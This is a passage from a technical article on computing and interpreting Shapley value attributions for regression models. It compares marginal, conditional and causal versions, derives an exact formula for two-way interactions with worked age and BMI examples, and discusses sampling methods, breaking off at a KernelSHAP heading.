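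Aas and colleagues propose several ways around this. One assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian, as in the table for person A. Another keeps each variable's observed distribution and assumes only that the dependence between variables is Gaussian. A third weights the people in the sample by how close they are to the known values. In their simulations, weighting worked very well when only a few values were known, and the Gaussian methods did better when more were known, so they favour a combination. The Gaussian methods still don't handle yes-or-no variables well. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables to approximate the conditional distributions.

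### Why experiments do not settle it

Supporters of each version have tested it in simulations, and each side's results favored its own version. Aas and colleagues fitted a linear regression to three correlated Gaussian variables and measured each method's distance from the exact conditional attributions. The marginal version did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models with Gaussian variables, but measured the distance from $\beta_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, which is the marginal attribution, and found the conditional version inaccurate. The experiments confirm the known fact that the two versions differ when variables are correlated.

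Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose, because the marginal version is "true to the model" and the conditional one is "true to the data". To illustrate the first, they predicted loan defaults and then replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked variables with the variables' means. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the variables by the marginal version. The test favours that version by design, because in a linear model without interaction terms a marginal attribution measures the effect of replacing a variable with its mean. The test still shows that the conditional version can direct applicants to variables that have no effect on the lender's decision.

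Chen and colleagues' second example is more informative because the genes that matter are known whichever version is used. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a penalised regression that tends to pick one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones. However, marginal attributions worked about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a penalised regression that spreads coefficients over correlated variables. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. For a regression, it may therefore be better to deal with correlated variables when fitting the model than when explaining it.

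### Interventions on inputs and in the world

Janzing and colleagues give the marginal version a causal justification. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. If we enter A's age and let the BMI entry vary as it does in the population, the average output is $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$, which is the marginal value function. Entering an age does not change anyone's BMI, so the calculation does not need to account for any dependence between the two. This argument requires no knowledge of causal relationships outside the model. For the same reason, we cannot use the result to predict what would happen to a patient whose actual BMI changed.

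Neither the conditional nor the marginal version gives the right expected cholesterol for every intervention. Suppose that the worked model correctly describes how cholesterol responds to age and BMI, and that the two are correlated only because ageing raises BMI. If everyone became one standard deviation older than average, their BMI would average 0.25 and their expected cholesterol would be 0.40, which is the conditional value in A's table, not the marginal value of 0.30. If everyone's BMI became −1 instead, their ages would not change and their expected cholesterol would be 0, which is the marginal value, not the conditional value of 0.025.

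*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a fourth version, which values each coalition by the effect of intervening on its variables in the world, so it needs a causal graph. If ageing causes changes in BMI, the four coalition values for A are 0.10, 0.40, 0 and −0.10, and the attributions are 0.10 for age and −0.30 for BMI. The method can also separate a variable's direct effect from its effect through other variables.

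Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge differently, by counting only the orders in which causes enter before their effects. With the conditional value function, A's age gets 0.30 and A's BMI gets −0.50. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the marginal version is the same with or without this restriction, because treating the variables as independent removes the relationships between them. With an interaction term, this holds only if we also drop the causal order. If we kept age first, the marginal attributions would be 0.20 for age and −0.40 for BMI.

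The marginal version describes interventions in the world if four conditions hold: the regression is correct, no predictor affects another, the outside causes that make the predictors correlated influence the outcome only through the predictors, and the outcome does not influence any predictor. If people gain weight as they get older, age affects BMI and the second condition fails. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that studies rarely state the assumptions behind a causal reading, and that these assumptions hold even more rarely.

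In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) simulate small systems in which some of these conditions fail. SHAP importance was high for direct causes, as it should be, but it was also high for a consequence of the outcome, although changing that variable would not have changed the outcome. It was low for a variable that acted only through another predictor, although changing that variable would have had a large effect. We often cannot determine from the data alone which case applies, because with linear relationships and Gaussian noise the direction of causation is generally not identifiable. The causal graph then has to come from subject knowledge.

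### A choice that intervals do not cover

A confidence or credible interval for an attribution describes how uncertain the attribution is for a given value function, but doesn't include uncertainty about which value function to choose. As the sample grows, the interval for A's age would narrow around 0.05 under the marginal version, 0.0875 under the conditional version and 0.10 under the baseline version. With enough data, each interval would exclude the other two values, although each would be correct for its own value function.

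Recent work on inference therefore chooses the value function first. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for population averages of absolute and squared marginal attributions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) constructs them for a conditional measure of importance. Readers cannot infer from convention which version a study used. Whitehouse and colleagues call the marginal version dominant, and the most common software computes it, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* says the conditional version has become standard.

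The marginal version is the more natural default for explaining a fitted regression. It assigns zero to variables the model ignores and requires no conditional distributions. Van de Wiel and colleagues use it, and it yields a short exact formula for models with two-way interactions. When predictors are strongly correlated, the conditional attributions are worth computing as well, at least under a Gaussian assumption. If the two versions give a variable opposite signs for some person, the data and the model alone do not determine which sign to report.

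## The exact formula for models with interactions

Computing A's attributions took four coalition values, and with 14 variables it would take 16,384. For regressions with two-way products, van de Wiel and colleagues derived a formula that gives the same marginal attributions directly from the coefficients. With centred variables it is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k \ne j} \beta_{jk}\,\bigl(x_j x_k - \mathbb{E}[X_j X_k]\bigr).$$

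Each variable keeps the whole of its own term and receives half of every product it appears in, measured from that product's mean.

### One product at a time

Shapley values are linear, so we can take the terms of the regression one at a time. The term $\beta_j x_j$ goes entirely to variable $j$, as in a model without interactions, which leaves only the product terms.

For a single product, $\beta_{jk} x_j x_k$, only the order in which $j$ and $k$ enter matters, because learning any third variable does not change the product's expected value. Before either is known, the expected value of $x_j x_k$ is $\mathbb{E}[X_j X_k]$. Once one is known, it is that variable's value times the mean of the other, which is zero because the variables are centred. Once both are known, it is $x_j x_k$. The variable that enters first therefore adds $-\beta_{jk}\mathbb{E}[X_j X_k]$, and the one that enters second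 adds $\beta_{jk}x_j x_k$. Variable $k$ precedes $j$ in half of all orderings, so each variable receives the average of these two amounts. Summing over every variable that interacts with $j$ gives the formula.

Van de Wiel and colleagues prove the result by counting coalitions. Among the coalitions of $\ell$ variables that $j$ could join, a share $\ell/(p-1)$ contain $k$. Each size has a total weight of $1/p$, so the coalitions that contain $k$ have a total weight of

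$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{p-1} \frac{\ell}{p(p-1)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The last step of the published proof has $p-2-\ell$ in a sum where it should have $p-1-\ell$, but the result is correct. The theorem's factor of one half is correct only if the regression includes each pair once, as the theorem assumes. This matters more than the proof error when programming the formula, because the article first writes the regression with a sum over all $j \ne k$, which literally includes each pair twice. If a program adds both $\beta_{jk}x_jx_k$ and $\beta_{kj}x_kx_j$ to the prediction, the coefficient of $x_jx_k$ is $2\beta_{jk}$ and the factor of one half cancels.

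For centred variables, $\mathbb{E}[X_j X_k]$ is the covariance of $X_j$ and $X_k$, which we can estimate from the sample. The formula uses nothing else about their distribution, so the variables need not be Gaussian.

The formula also has a simple relation to the personalised unit-change effect $E_{ij}$, the slope of variable $j$ for person $i$ given that person's other values. Rearranging the terms gives

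$$\phi_{ij} = x_{ij}\,\frac{\beta_j + E_{ij}}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \ne j}\beta_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[X_jX_k].$$

The attribution for variable $j$ is the difference between the person's value and the mean, multiplied by the average of two slopes, minus a constant that is the same for everyone. One is the slope for someone who is average in all other variables, and the other is the slope for this person. The attribution therefore depends on how sensitive the person is to $j$, unless their value of $j$ is average, in which case it is just the negative of the constant.

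### Variables that are not centred

If the means $\mu_j$ and $\mu_k$ are not zero, knowing only $x_j$ makes the expected product $x_j\mu_k$, and knowing only $x_k$ makes it $\mu_j x_k$. The same argument then gives

$$\phi_j = \beta_j(x_j - \mu_j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \ne j}\beta_{jk}\bigl(x_jx_k - \mathbb{E}[X_jX_k] + \mu_k x_j - \mu_j x_k\bigr).$$

We can test this on the recoded model, $-0.90\,x_1 + 0.40\,x_1z$, in which $z$ is BMI plus 3. Person A has $x_1 = 1$ and $z = 2$. The mean of $z$ is 3, and the mean of $x_1z$ is still 0.25 because age is centred. A's age therefore receives

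$$-0.90 + 0.20 \times (2 - 0.25 + 3 - 0) = -0.90 + 0.95 = 0.05,$$

as it did under the original coding. BMI receives 0.20 × (2 − 0.25 + 0 − 3) = −0.25, which has not changed either.

Applying the centred formula to the recoded model by mistake would give −0.55 for age and 0.35 for BMI. These also sum to −0.20, because the two terms that the centred formula leaves out cancel when we add the attributions of a pair. Checking the sum therefore does not catch this error. It is safer to centre after the fit, by converting the coefficients with Afshartous and Preston's formulas and then applying the centred formula. The conversion does not change the predictions, even for a model fitted with shrinkage.

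For one variable, the formula uses $p-1$ products, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas the number of coalitions doubles with each added variable. To explain one person completely, we compute every product once and give half to each of its variables. This takes 85 products in the cholesterol model, while going through all coalitions with 1,000 people as background data would take about 16 million predictions. With 30 variables, there are 435 products and more than a billion coalitions.

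### Persons A, B and C

In the worked model, half the interaction coefficient is 0.20 and the mean of the product is 0.25.

| Person | Age | BMI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 + 0.20 × (−1 − 0.25) = 0.05 | 0.20 × (−1 − 0.25) = −0.25 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.30 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45 | 0.20 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 + 0.20 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.05 | 0.20 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.05 | −0.10 |

Each person's Shapley values sum to their prediction minus the mean prediction, as efficiency requires, and A's values match those from the coalition table. A and B are the same age, but age adds 0.45 to B's prediction and almost nothing to A's. A's prediction is below average entirely because of BMI.

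Person C is average in both variables but still receives −0.05 for each. The correlation between age and BMI adds 0.10 to the mean prediction. Learning that C's age is average reduces the expected product to zero, which lowers the expected prediction by 0.10. Learning C's BMI afterwards changes nothing. If we learn BMI first, the −0.10 is attributed to BMI instead, so averaging over the two orders gives each variable half. If age and BMI were uncorrelated, both attributions would be zero.

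A variable's attribution can be zero for a person whose value is not average. For someone of average BMI, the attribution of age is $0.30\,x_1 - 0.05$, which is zero one-sixth of a standard deviation above the mean age. With a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 10, that is just under 52. The shift is small here, but a variable's attribution includes one such constant for each correlated variable it interacts with, and there may be many. The constants make a variable's attributions average zero over the population.

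### Categories, curves and three-way products

A categorical variable with several levels enters a regression as several columns, but it is one characteristic of a person and should be treated as one player. Van de Wiel and colleagues show that its attribution is the sum of the attributions of its columns if the model has no products between those columns. Grouping the columns this way does not change the attributions of the other variables.

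The separate attributions to a categorical variable's columns have little meaning because they depend on the reference category. Suppose 50 per cent of people have never smoked, 30 per cent are former smokers and 20 per cent are current smokers. With never-smokers as the reference, let the coefficients be 0.10 for former and 0.30 for current smokers. Someone who has never smoked then receives 0.10 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.03 from the former-smoker column and 0.30 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06 from the current-smoker column. If we make current smokers the reference, the coefficients become −0.30 for never and −0.20 for former smokers, and the same person receives −0.15 and +0.06. The sum is −0.09 under both codings, so only the sum is worth reporting.

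A term in one variable alone, such as a square, spline or logarithm, is attributed entirely to that variable. Hu and Wang (2023) show this in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* for any model that is a sum of lower-order parts. A term $\beta_{jj}x_j^2$ therefore adds $\beta_{jj}(x_j^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_j^2])$ to $\phi_j$, with no halving. Adding $0.10\,x_1^2$ to the worked model would lower C's attribution for age by 0.10 and leave the attributions of A and B unchanged, because their squared age of 1 equals the mean.

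In a term such as $x_1^2x_2$, the transformed variable $x_1^2$ has a mean of 1 even if age ($x_1$) is centred. We then have to use the uncentred formula, with $x_1^2$ in place of $x_j$.

For a product of three variables, $\beta_{jkl}x_jx_kx_l$, variable $j$ enters first among the three in a third of the orderings, last in a third, and in the middle otherwise. With centred variables, and $\sigma_{jk}$ for the covariance of $j$ and $k$, its share of the term is

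$$\beta_{jkl}\left[\frac{x_jx_kx_l - \mathbb{E}[X_jX_kX_l]}{3} + \frac{x_j\sigma_{kl}}{3} - \frac{x_k\sigma_{jl} + x_l\sigma_{jk}}{6}\right].$$

If the variables are independent, only the first product remains and each variable receives a third of it. Correlation makes the shares unequal. Suppose we add to the worked model a third standardised variable, independent of age and BMI, and a three-way product with a coefficient of 0.30. For someone one standard deviation above average in all three variables, this term contributes 0.30. The new variable receives 0.125, and age and BMI receive 0.0875 each. The new variable receives more because age and BMI are positively correlated, so learning its value alone raises the expected product, while learning only age or only BMI does not.

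Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) write out the general expressions for models of this kind in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* and call them lengthy. The computation is still quick, since with 14 variables each variable appears in only 78 triples. Estimating the coefficients is harder than computing the Shapley values. Van de Wiel and colleagues also doubt that a regression with three-way products is much easier to interpret than a machine-learning model.

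### Logistic and Cox models

The formula applies to logistic and Cox regression on the scale of the linear predictor, the weighted sum of variables in each model. Logistic regression uses this sum to predict the log-odds of an event, then converts the log-odds to a probability. Cox regression, the standard model for the time until an event, uses the sum in a similar way to model the hazard, the rate at which the event happens to those who have not yet had it. The formula does not apply to probabilities or survival curves, because they are not sums of terms that we can attribute one by one.

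Two risk factors can interact on the probability scale even when the regression has no interaction term. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are $-4 + 2a + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent risk factors, each present in half of the population. The probability of disease is 0.018 with neither factor, 0.119 with one, and 0.5 with both. Factor $a$ therefore raises the probability by 0.10 in people without $b$ and by 0.38 in people with it.

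On the log-odds scale, the attribution to $a$ is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for everyone who has it. On the probability scale, it is 0.16 for a person who also has $b$ and 0.09 for one who does not. We can get the two probability-scale values only by working through the coalitions.

Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove the corresponding result for Cox regression. Even if the model has no product terms and the variables are independent, the hazard and the survival probability contain interactions. Attributions of the survival probability also change over time. At time zero, everyone's survival probability is 1, so every attribution is zero, even for a variable with a large and constant effect on the log-hazard.

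Van de Wiel and colleagues consider the linear predictor a reasonable scale because the coefficients are also on that scale. It also makes effects easier to see when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Attributing the probability instead would make both cues look nearly irrelevant.

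The choice between the log-odds and probability scales affects which variables appear important. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares the two scales for one model and finds that the variables rank in a different order on each. Its probability attributions are rescaled log-odds attributions, so the comparison is only rough. Using the model to make decisions does not determine which scale to choose, because any cut-off on the probability corresponds to a cut-off on the linear predictor, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out for logistic and probit models.

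Log-odds are hard for patients and doctors to read. Exponentiating helps a little, since an attribution of 1 then means that the factor multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This multiplication starts from the odds at the mean log-odds, which is −2 in the example and corresponds to a probability of 0.12. The mean probability is 0.19, so we should not describe the factor as multiplying the average person's risk.

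### The link with functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA, a technique from statistics, writes a function as a constant plus one component for each variable, one for each pair, and so on up. Each component contains what the smaller ones leave unexplained. With the marginal value function, we obtain the components from coalition values. The component of $j$ is $v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The component of a pair is the change from knowing both variables, minus the changes from knowing each of them alone. For a centred regression with two-way products this gives

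$$f_j = \beta_jx_j - \sum_{k \ne j}\beta_{jk}\sigma_{jk}, \qquad f_{jk} = \beta_{jk}(x_jx_k + \sigma_{jk}).$$

Hiabu and colleagues prove that a marginal attribution is always the variable's own component, plus half of each pair component that includes the variable, a third of each triple, and so on. Their proof treats each component as a game whose value is zero until all of its variables have entered. The variables are then interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Substituting the two expressions above into this rule gives the formula of van de Wiel and colleagues. *PolySHAP* (2026) uses the same rule to recover Shapley values from a polynomial fitted to coalition values.

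Hu and Wang state the equal division only for independent variables and write that there is no such simple solution otherwise. This is compatible with the result of Hiabu and colleagues because the two results concern different decompositions. Hu and Wang require the components to be uncorrelated with one another in a particular way, while Hiabu and colleagues define them through marginal averages, so the equal division holds however strongly the variables correlate. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, develop the version with uncorrelated components for dependent inputs, and splitting those components equally gives yet another set of attributions. They also report that components of one and two variables captured most of the variance in the outputs of the models they studied, which gives some support for stopping at two-way products.

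For person A, the components are 0.20 for age, −0.10 for BMI and −0.30 for the pair. Adding half of −0.30 to each of the first two gives 0.05 for age and −0.25 for BMI, as before. BMI's own component is −0.10 for everybody, whatever their BMI. This is the same 0.10 that C loses, and it disappears once we fix a person's BMI at any value.

### Is an equal split fair?

Critics of Shapley values have objected to the equal division for several reasons. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that in a model that is purely a product of $d$ variables, every variable receives $f(x)/d$, regardless of its value. If the worked model consisted only of its product, and age and BMI were uncorrelated, someone 3 standard deviations above average in age and 0.1 standard deviations above average in BMI would have a prediction of 0.12, and each variable would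 receive 0.06. It seems odd that a barely unusual BMI counts as much as a very unusual age.

The oddity comes from the product, however. Setting either variable to its average removes the whole 0.12, so there is no reason to credit one variable with more of it than the other. This person's prediction is more sensitive to BMI than to age, since one more unit of BMI would add 1.20 and one more unit of age only 0.04. The unit-change effect shows this difference in sensitivity, but a measure of contribution doesn't have to.

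*Shapley Sets* (2023) confuses the same two questions in its example. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with independent, centred variables, a person with $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$ gets an attribution of 1 for each variable. The paper objects that changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ would have twice the effect of changing $x_1$, and proposes giving $x_2$ and $x_3$ a single joint attribution. Joint attributions avoid an arbitrary split, but they are of little use in a regression with all two-way products. Every variable there interacts with every other, so grouping interacting variables would leave one group with the entire prediction.

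*Feature Importance* (2023) makes the more basic objection that it is unclear why we should expect importance to be additive when variables interact. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. In a regression, the value is in the units of the outcome, and the formula shows which terms it consists of. The objection to additivity is harder to dismiss. We impose additivity because we want to divide a prediction, and someone who only wants to know whether a variable matters does not need it.

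Even with additivity, the equal split is one choice among many. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe all the rules that divide each joint effect among its variables using non-negative weights that sum to one. These rules all satisfy efficiency, which they regard as the property that matters for explaining predictions. They consider the remaining axioms much less relevant here than in game theory. Equal weights follow only if we require symmetry, which assumes we have no reason to favour one variable over another. Sometimes we do have a reason, for example if one variable causes the other.

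How much the split matters varies from person to person. For A, the joint effect is −0.30. Giving all of it to BMI would leave age with 0.20, and giving all of it to age would leave age with −0.10, so the sign of A's age attribution depends on the split. A's BMI would receive between −0.40 and −0.10, which is negative under every split. For B, the joint effect is 0.50. Age would receive between 0.20 and 0.70, which is always positive, but BMI would receive between −0.10 and 0.40, so its sign depends on the split. I would trust a statement such as "A's low BMI lowers the prediction" much more than one about whether A's age raises or lowers it.

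### Reporting more than one number per variable

Fumagalli and colleagues call the two ends of these ranges the pure effect and the full effect. The pure effect is the change from knowing a variable when nothing else is known, and it leaves out all interactions. The full effect is the change from knowing the variable when everything else is known, and it includes each of its interactions completely. The Shapley value includes a share of each interaction. With two-way products that share is one half, so the Shapley value is exactly midway between the two effects.

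| Person | Variable | Pure | Shapley | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Age | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| A | BMI | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| B | Age | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B | BMI | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| C | Age | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| C | BMI | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus its mean. A's pure effects sum to 0.10 because they leave out the joint effect of −0.30. The full effects, which are the unit-change effects multiplied by the person's distance from the mean, count the joint effect twice.

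The three measures can also disagree in sign for real models. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative pure effect, while its Shapley value and full effect are positive because it reverses the meaning of "bad".

With more than two variables, a variable may have both positive and negative joint effects, which partly cancel in the full effect. What a split could give the variable then ranges from its pure effect plus all the negative joint effects to its pure effect plus all the positive ones, so the pure and full effects no longer mark the limits. This range can be wide for a variable with 13 partners.

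Another option is to report the main-effect and interaction parts of each attribution separately, as Van de Wiel and colleagues do for the cholesterol model. Averaged in absolute value over people, the main-effect part was larger for most variables. BMI was the exception, as it is in the worked model. The averages of the two parts do not add up to the mean absolute attribution, because the parts can cancel within a person.

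This division depends on its own convention. Van de Wiel and colleagues count $\beta_jx_j$ as the main-effect part, so A's age has 0.30 from its main effect and −0.25 from the interaction. Functional ANOVA gives 0.20 and −0.15, which also sum to 0.05. The first split depends on centring and would be −0.90 and 0.95 in the recoded model. The functional ANOVA split is safer to compare across analyses because it depends only on the predictions and the background data.

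Hiabu and colleagues go further and argue that, when variables correlate, an explanation is meaningful only if it lists its interactions. Their example is the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where the two variables have a correlation of 0.3. For a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the first variable's attribution is exactly zero, because its own component contributes 0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4. They call the zero misleading because the variable clearly affects the outcome. The zero is correct as this person's total, but a reader could easily conclude that the variable has no effect.

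In their analysis of bicycle rentals, Shapley values for the hour of the day differ between days at the same hour, and the values alone do not explain why. The components show that on working days people rent more bicycles in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. Whether it is a working day has no main effect.

The Shapley–Taylor interaction index of Dhamdhere and colleagues also gives each variable and each pair its own value, and these values sum to the prediction minus its mean. For A they are 0.20, −0.10 and −0.30, the same as the functional ANOVA components. The older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single variables and adds −0.30 for the pair, so its values sum to −0.50 rather than −0.20. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise this failure to add up, which can exaggerate interactions.

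In general, there is no single correct interaction value. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the usual axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely but no longer give a unique answer once pairs receive their own values. The difficulty is how to assign interactions that involve more variables than the largest group given its own value. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes a sequence of explanations that starts with Shapley values, which fold all interactions into single variables, and shows progressively larger groups separately until it reaches the complete decomposition. A regression with only two-way products has no interactions among three or more variables, so the sequence is complete at pairs.

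A complete account of one person in the cholesterol model has 99 components, compared with 14 attributions if each indicator counts as a variable. A workable compromise is to report the attributions and add the largest joint effects for any variable whose attribution could change sign if we split those effects differently. For A, we would report 0.05 for age together with the −0.30 joint effect of age and BMI.

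## Computing by sampling, and when a few evaluations are exact

The closed formula uses the coefficients of a regression with two-way products, so it does not apply when we have only a function that returns predictions, when we want to explain a probability instead of a linear predictor, or when we do not know the order of the model. We then have to compute coalition values, and with many variables there are too many to compute them all, so we usually compute a random sample. This introduces Monte Carlo error, which, unlike the error from estimated coefficients, we can make as small as we like with more computation. For a model of order two, however, a few coalitions in matched pairs give the exact attributions without random sampling.

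### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling applies the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orderings. To explain one person's prediction, we proceed as follows.

1. Draw a random ordering of the variables.
2. Start with no values known, then make the person's values known one at a time in that order, computing the coalition value after each step.
3. Credit each variable with the change in the coalition value when its own value became known.
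4. Repeat this for $m$ orderings and average each variable's credits.

One ordering passes through $p+1$ coalitions and gives one contribution for every variable. Under the marginal value function, with 14 variables and 1,000 people as background data, each ordering takes about 15,000 predictions.

For person A in the worked model, age contributes 0.20 if it enters before BMI and −0.10 if it enters after. The two orders are equally likely, so the contribution has a mean of 0.05, which is the correct attribution, and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error after $m$ sampled orderings is $0.15/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.03 for 25 orderings and 0.015 for 100. With 25 orderings, about 5 per cent of runs would give A's age a negative attribution. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 900 orderings.

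The estimates for age and BMI sum to −0.20 in every run because their contributions sum to −0.20 in each ordering. If sampling overstates age's contribution by 0.03, it understates BMI's by 0.03, so checking the sum does not reveal Monte Carlo error.

The error depends on the strength of the interaction. The two possible contributions of age differ by the joint effect of age and BMI, which is −0.30 for A, and the standard deviation is half the size of that difference. For B, whose joint effect is 0.50, it is 0.25, and for C it is 0.05. For a variable with several partners and joint effects $f_{jk}$, the variance of a single contribution is

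$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k} f_{jk}^2 + \frac{1}{12}\Bigl(\sum_{k} f_{jk}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The second term arises because any two partners both precede $j$ in a third of all orderings, rather than the quarter expected if their positions relative to $j$ were independent, so their errors are correlated. Joint effects of opposite sign reduce this term but not the first, so a person's attribution can be small even when its Monte Carlo error is large.

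### An ordering and its reverse

If age enters first in an ordering, it enters last in the reverse ordering. Averaging its contributions in the two orderings gives A's age an exact Shapley value of (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = 0.05. With two variables, the average is exact because there are no other orderings. An ordering and its reverse also give exact values for any number of variables if the model has order two.

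Hu and Wang prove a slightly more general result. Take any coalition $S$ that does not contain variable $j$, and let $R$ be the set of all remaining variables except $j$. For a model of order two,

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl\{\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr] + \bigl[v(R\cup\{j\}) - v(R)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

By linearity, we can prove this one term of the model at a time. A term that does not involve $j$ has the same expected value before and after we learn $j$, so it cancels in both brackets. A term in $j$ alone changes by the same amount in both brackets, so the average is also that amount. The remaining terms involve $j$ and one other variable $k$. Since $k$ is in exactly one of $S$ and $R$, $j$ enters after $k$ in one bracket and before $k$ in the other. The average of the two is the Shapley value of $j$ for that term, and adding up the terms gives $\phi_j$.

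Explaining one variable thus requires four coalition values, however many variables there are. If $S$ is empty, the two brackets are the pure and the full effect of $j$. To explain all variables at once, we can use one ordering and its reverse, because the variables that precede $j$ in the ordering follow it in the reverse. This takes $2p$ different coalitions, or 28 with 14 variables, compared with 16,384 for the full calculation.

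The order of a model counts the distinct variables in a term, whatever their powers, so a square or a spline of one variable has order one and $x_1^2x_2$ has order two. The variables need not be centred, and a categorical variable with several columns can enter as a single player. The paired calculation is therefore a convenient check on code that implements the closed formula, because an error in centring or in the factor of one half would make the two results disagree.

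The proof assumes that learning a variable's value does not change the expected value of terms that do not contain it. Hu and Wang note that this holds for the baseline and marginal value functions but not for the conditional one. Suppose three yes-or-no variables are always equal, each is 1 half of the time, and the model is $f(x) = x_1$. For someone with all three equal to 1, under the conditional value function, whichever variable enters first gets the whole rise of 1/2, so each has a Shapley value of 1/6. Averaging over an ordering and its reverse gives 1/4 to the first and last variables and 0 to the middle one. The model has order one, but its conditional coalition values contain a three-way interaction.

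The result also fails when the model contains a three-way product. In the earlier example with a third variable, the exact shares of the three-way term were 0.0875 each for age and BMI and 0.125 for the third variable. The ordering age, BMI, third variable and its reverse instead give 0.15, −0.0375 and 0.1875. These still sum to 0.30, but BMI's share has the wrong sign.

### Models of higher order

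Hu and Wang extend the exact calculation to models of order $K \ge 3$. Let $d_m$ be the average contribution of variable $j$ over all coalitions of $m$ other variables. Then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{m=0}^{q} a_m\,(d_m + d_{p-m-1}), \qquad q = \left\lfloor \frac{K-1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the weights $a_m$ solve a small triangular system of equations. The calculation uses only the smallest and the largest coalitions. For orders three and four, $q = 1$, and solving the equations gives

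$$\phi_j = \frac{7-p}{12}\,(d_0 + d_{p-1}) + \frac{p-1}{12}\,(d_1 + d_{p-2}).$$

In the three-way example, age has $d_0 = 0$, $d_1 = -0.0375$ and $d_2 = 0.30$, which gives the correct value, 0.10 − 0.0125 = 0.0875. With 14 variables, the weights are −0.58 and 1.08. Because one weight is negative, the result is not an average of contributions, and it may be far off if the model has a higher order than we assumed.

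Hu and Wang say that orders three and four require $2p$ evaluations per variable, but they count each difference between two coalition values as one evaluation. Many coalitions can be reused across variables, so explaining all 14 variables requires evaluating 212 coalitions for orders three and four, and 940 for orders five and six.

If we don't know the order, Hu and Wang suggest computing the attributions for orders one, two, four, six and so on, and stopping when they barely change. A formula for a higher order than necessary still gives exact results but takes longer to compute.

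### Speed and accuracy in a simulation

Hu and Wang compared these methods with permutation sampling on 10,000 simulated observations, using models with 10 or 20 independent standard normal variables. The order-two model summed all the variables and four two-way products. The order-four model added two four-way products, and the order-six model also added a six-way product. They used the true models, so they estimated no coefficients, and the baseline value function, so each coalition value took a single prediction. The table gives the time in seconds to explain all 10,000 observations, with a coefficient of 1 for the six-way product.

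| Method | 10 variables, order 2 | order 4 | order 6 | 20 variables, order 2 | order 4 | order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, order known | 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.078 | 0.84 | 5.85 |
| Exact, every term known | 0.066 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Sampling, 25 orderings | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Sampling, 100 orderings | 2.35 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 5.04 |

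For order two and 10 variables, the exact method was 17 times as fast as sampling 25 orderings and 69 times as fast as sampling 100. This advantage disappears at order six with 20 variables, unless we know the terms and can explain them one by one. The stepwise search with 20 variables took more than 25 seconds when the order was unknown and the six-way product was strong. Hu and Wang did not optimise their code, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

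They plot the sampling errors instead of tabulating them, but their standard error for the model of order two,

$$\frac{|(x_1-z_1)(x_2-z_2)|}{2\sqrt{m}},$$

where $z$ is the reference point, lets us work out the typical size. With the mean as reference point, the root mean square error over the population is 0.10 for 25 orderings and 0.05 for 100. They also used the 97.5th percentile of each variable as the reference point, which is far from most people and so makes the interactions stronger. The errors are then 0.48 and 0.24. In one run with 25 orderings, two of the variables came out almost exactly right for everyone, because each happened to precede the other in about half of the orderings. Reversing the orderings guarantees this balance.

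### KernelSHAP

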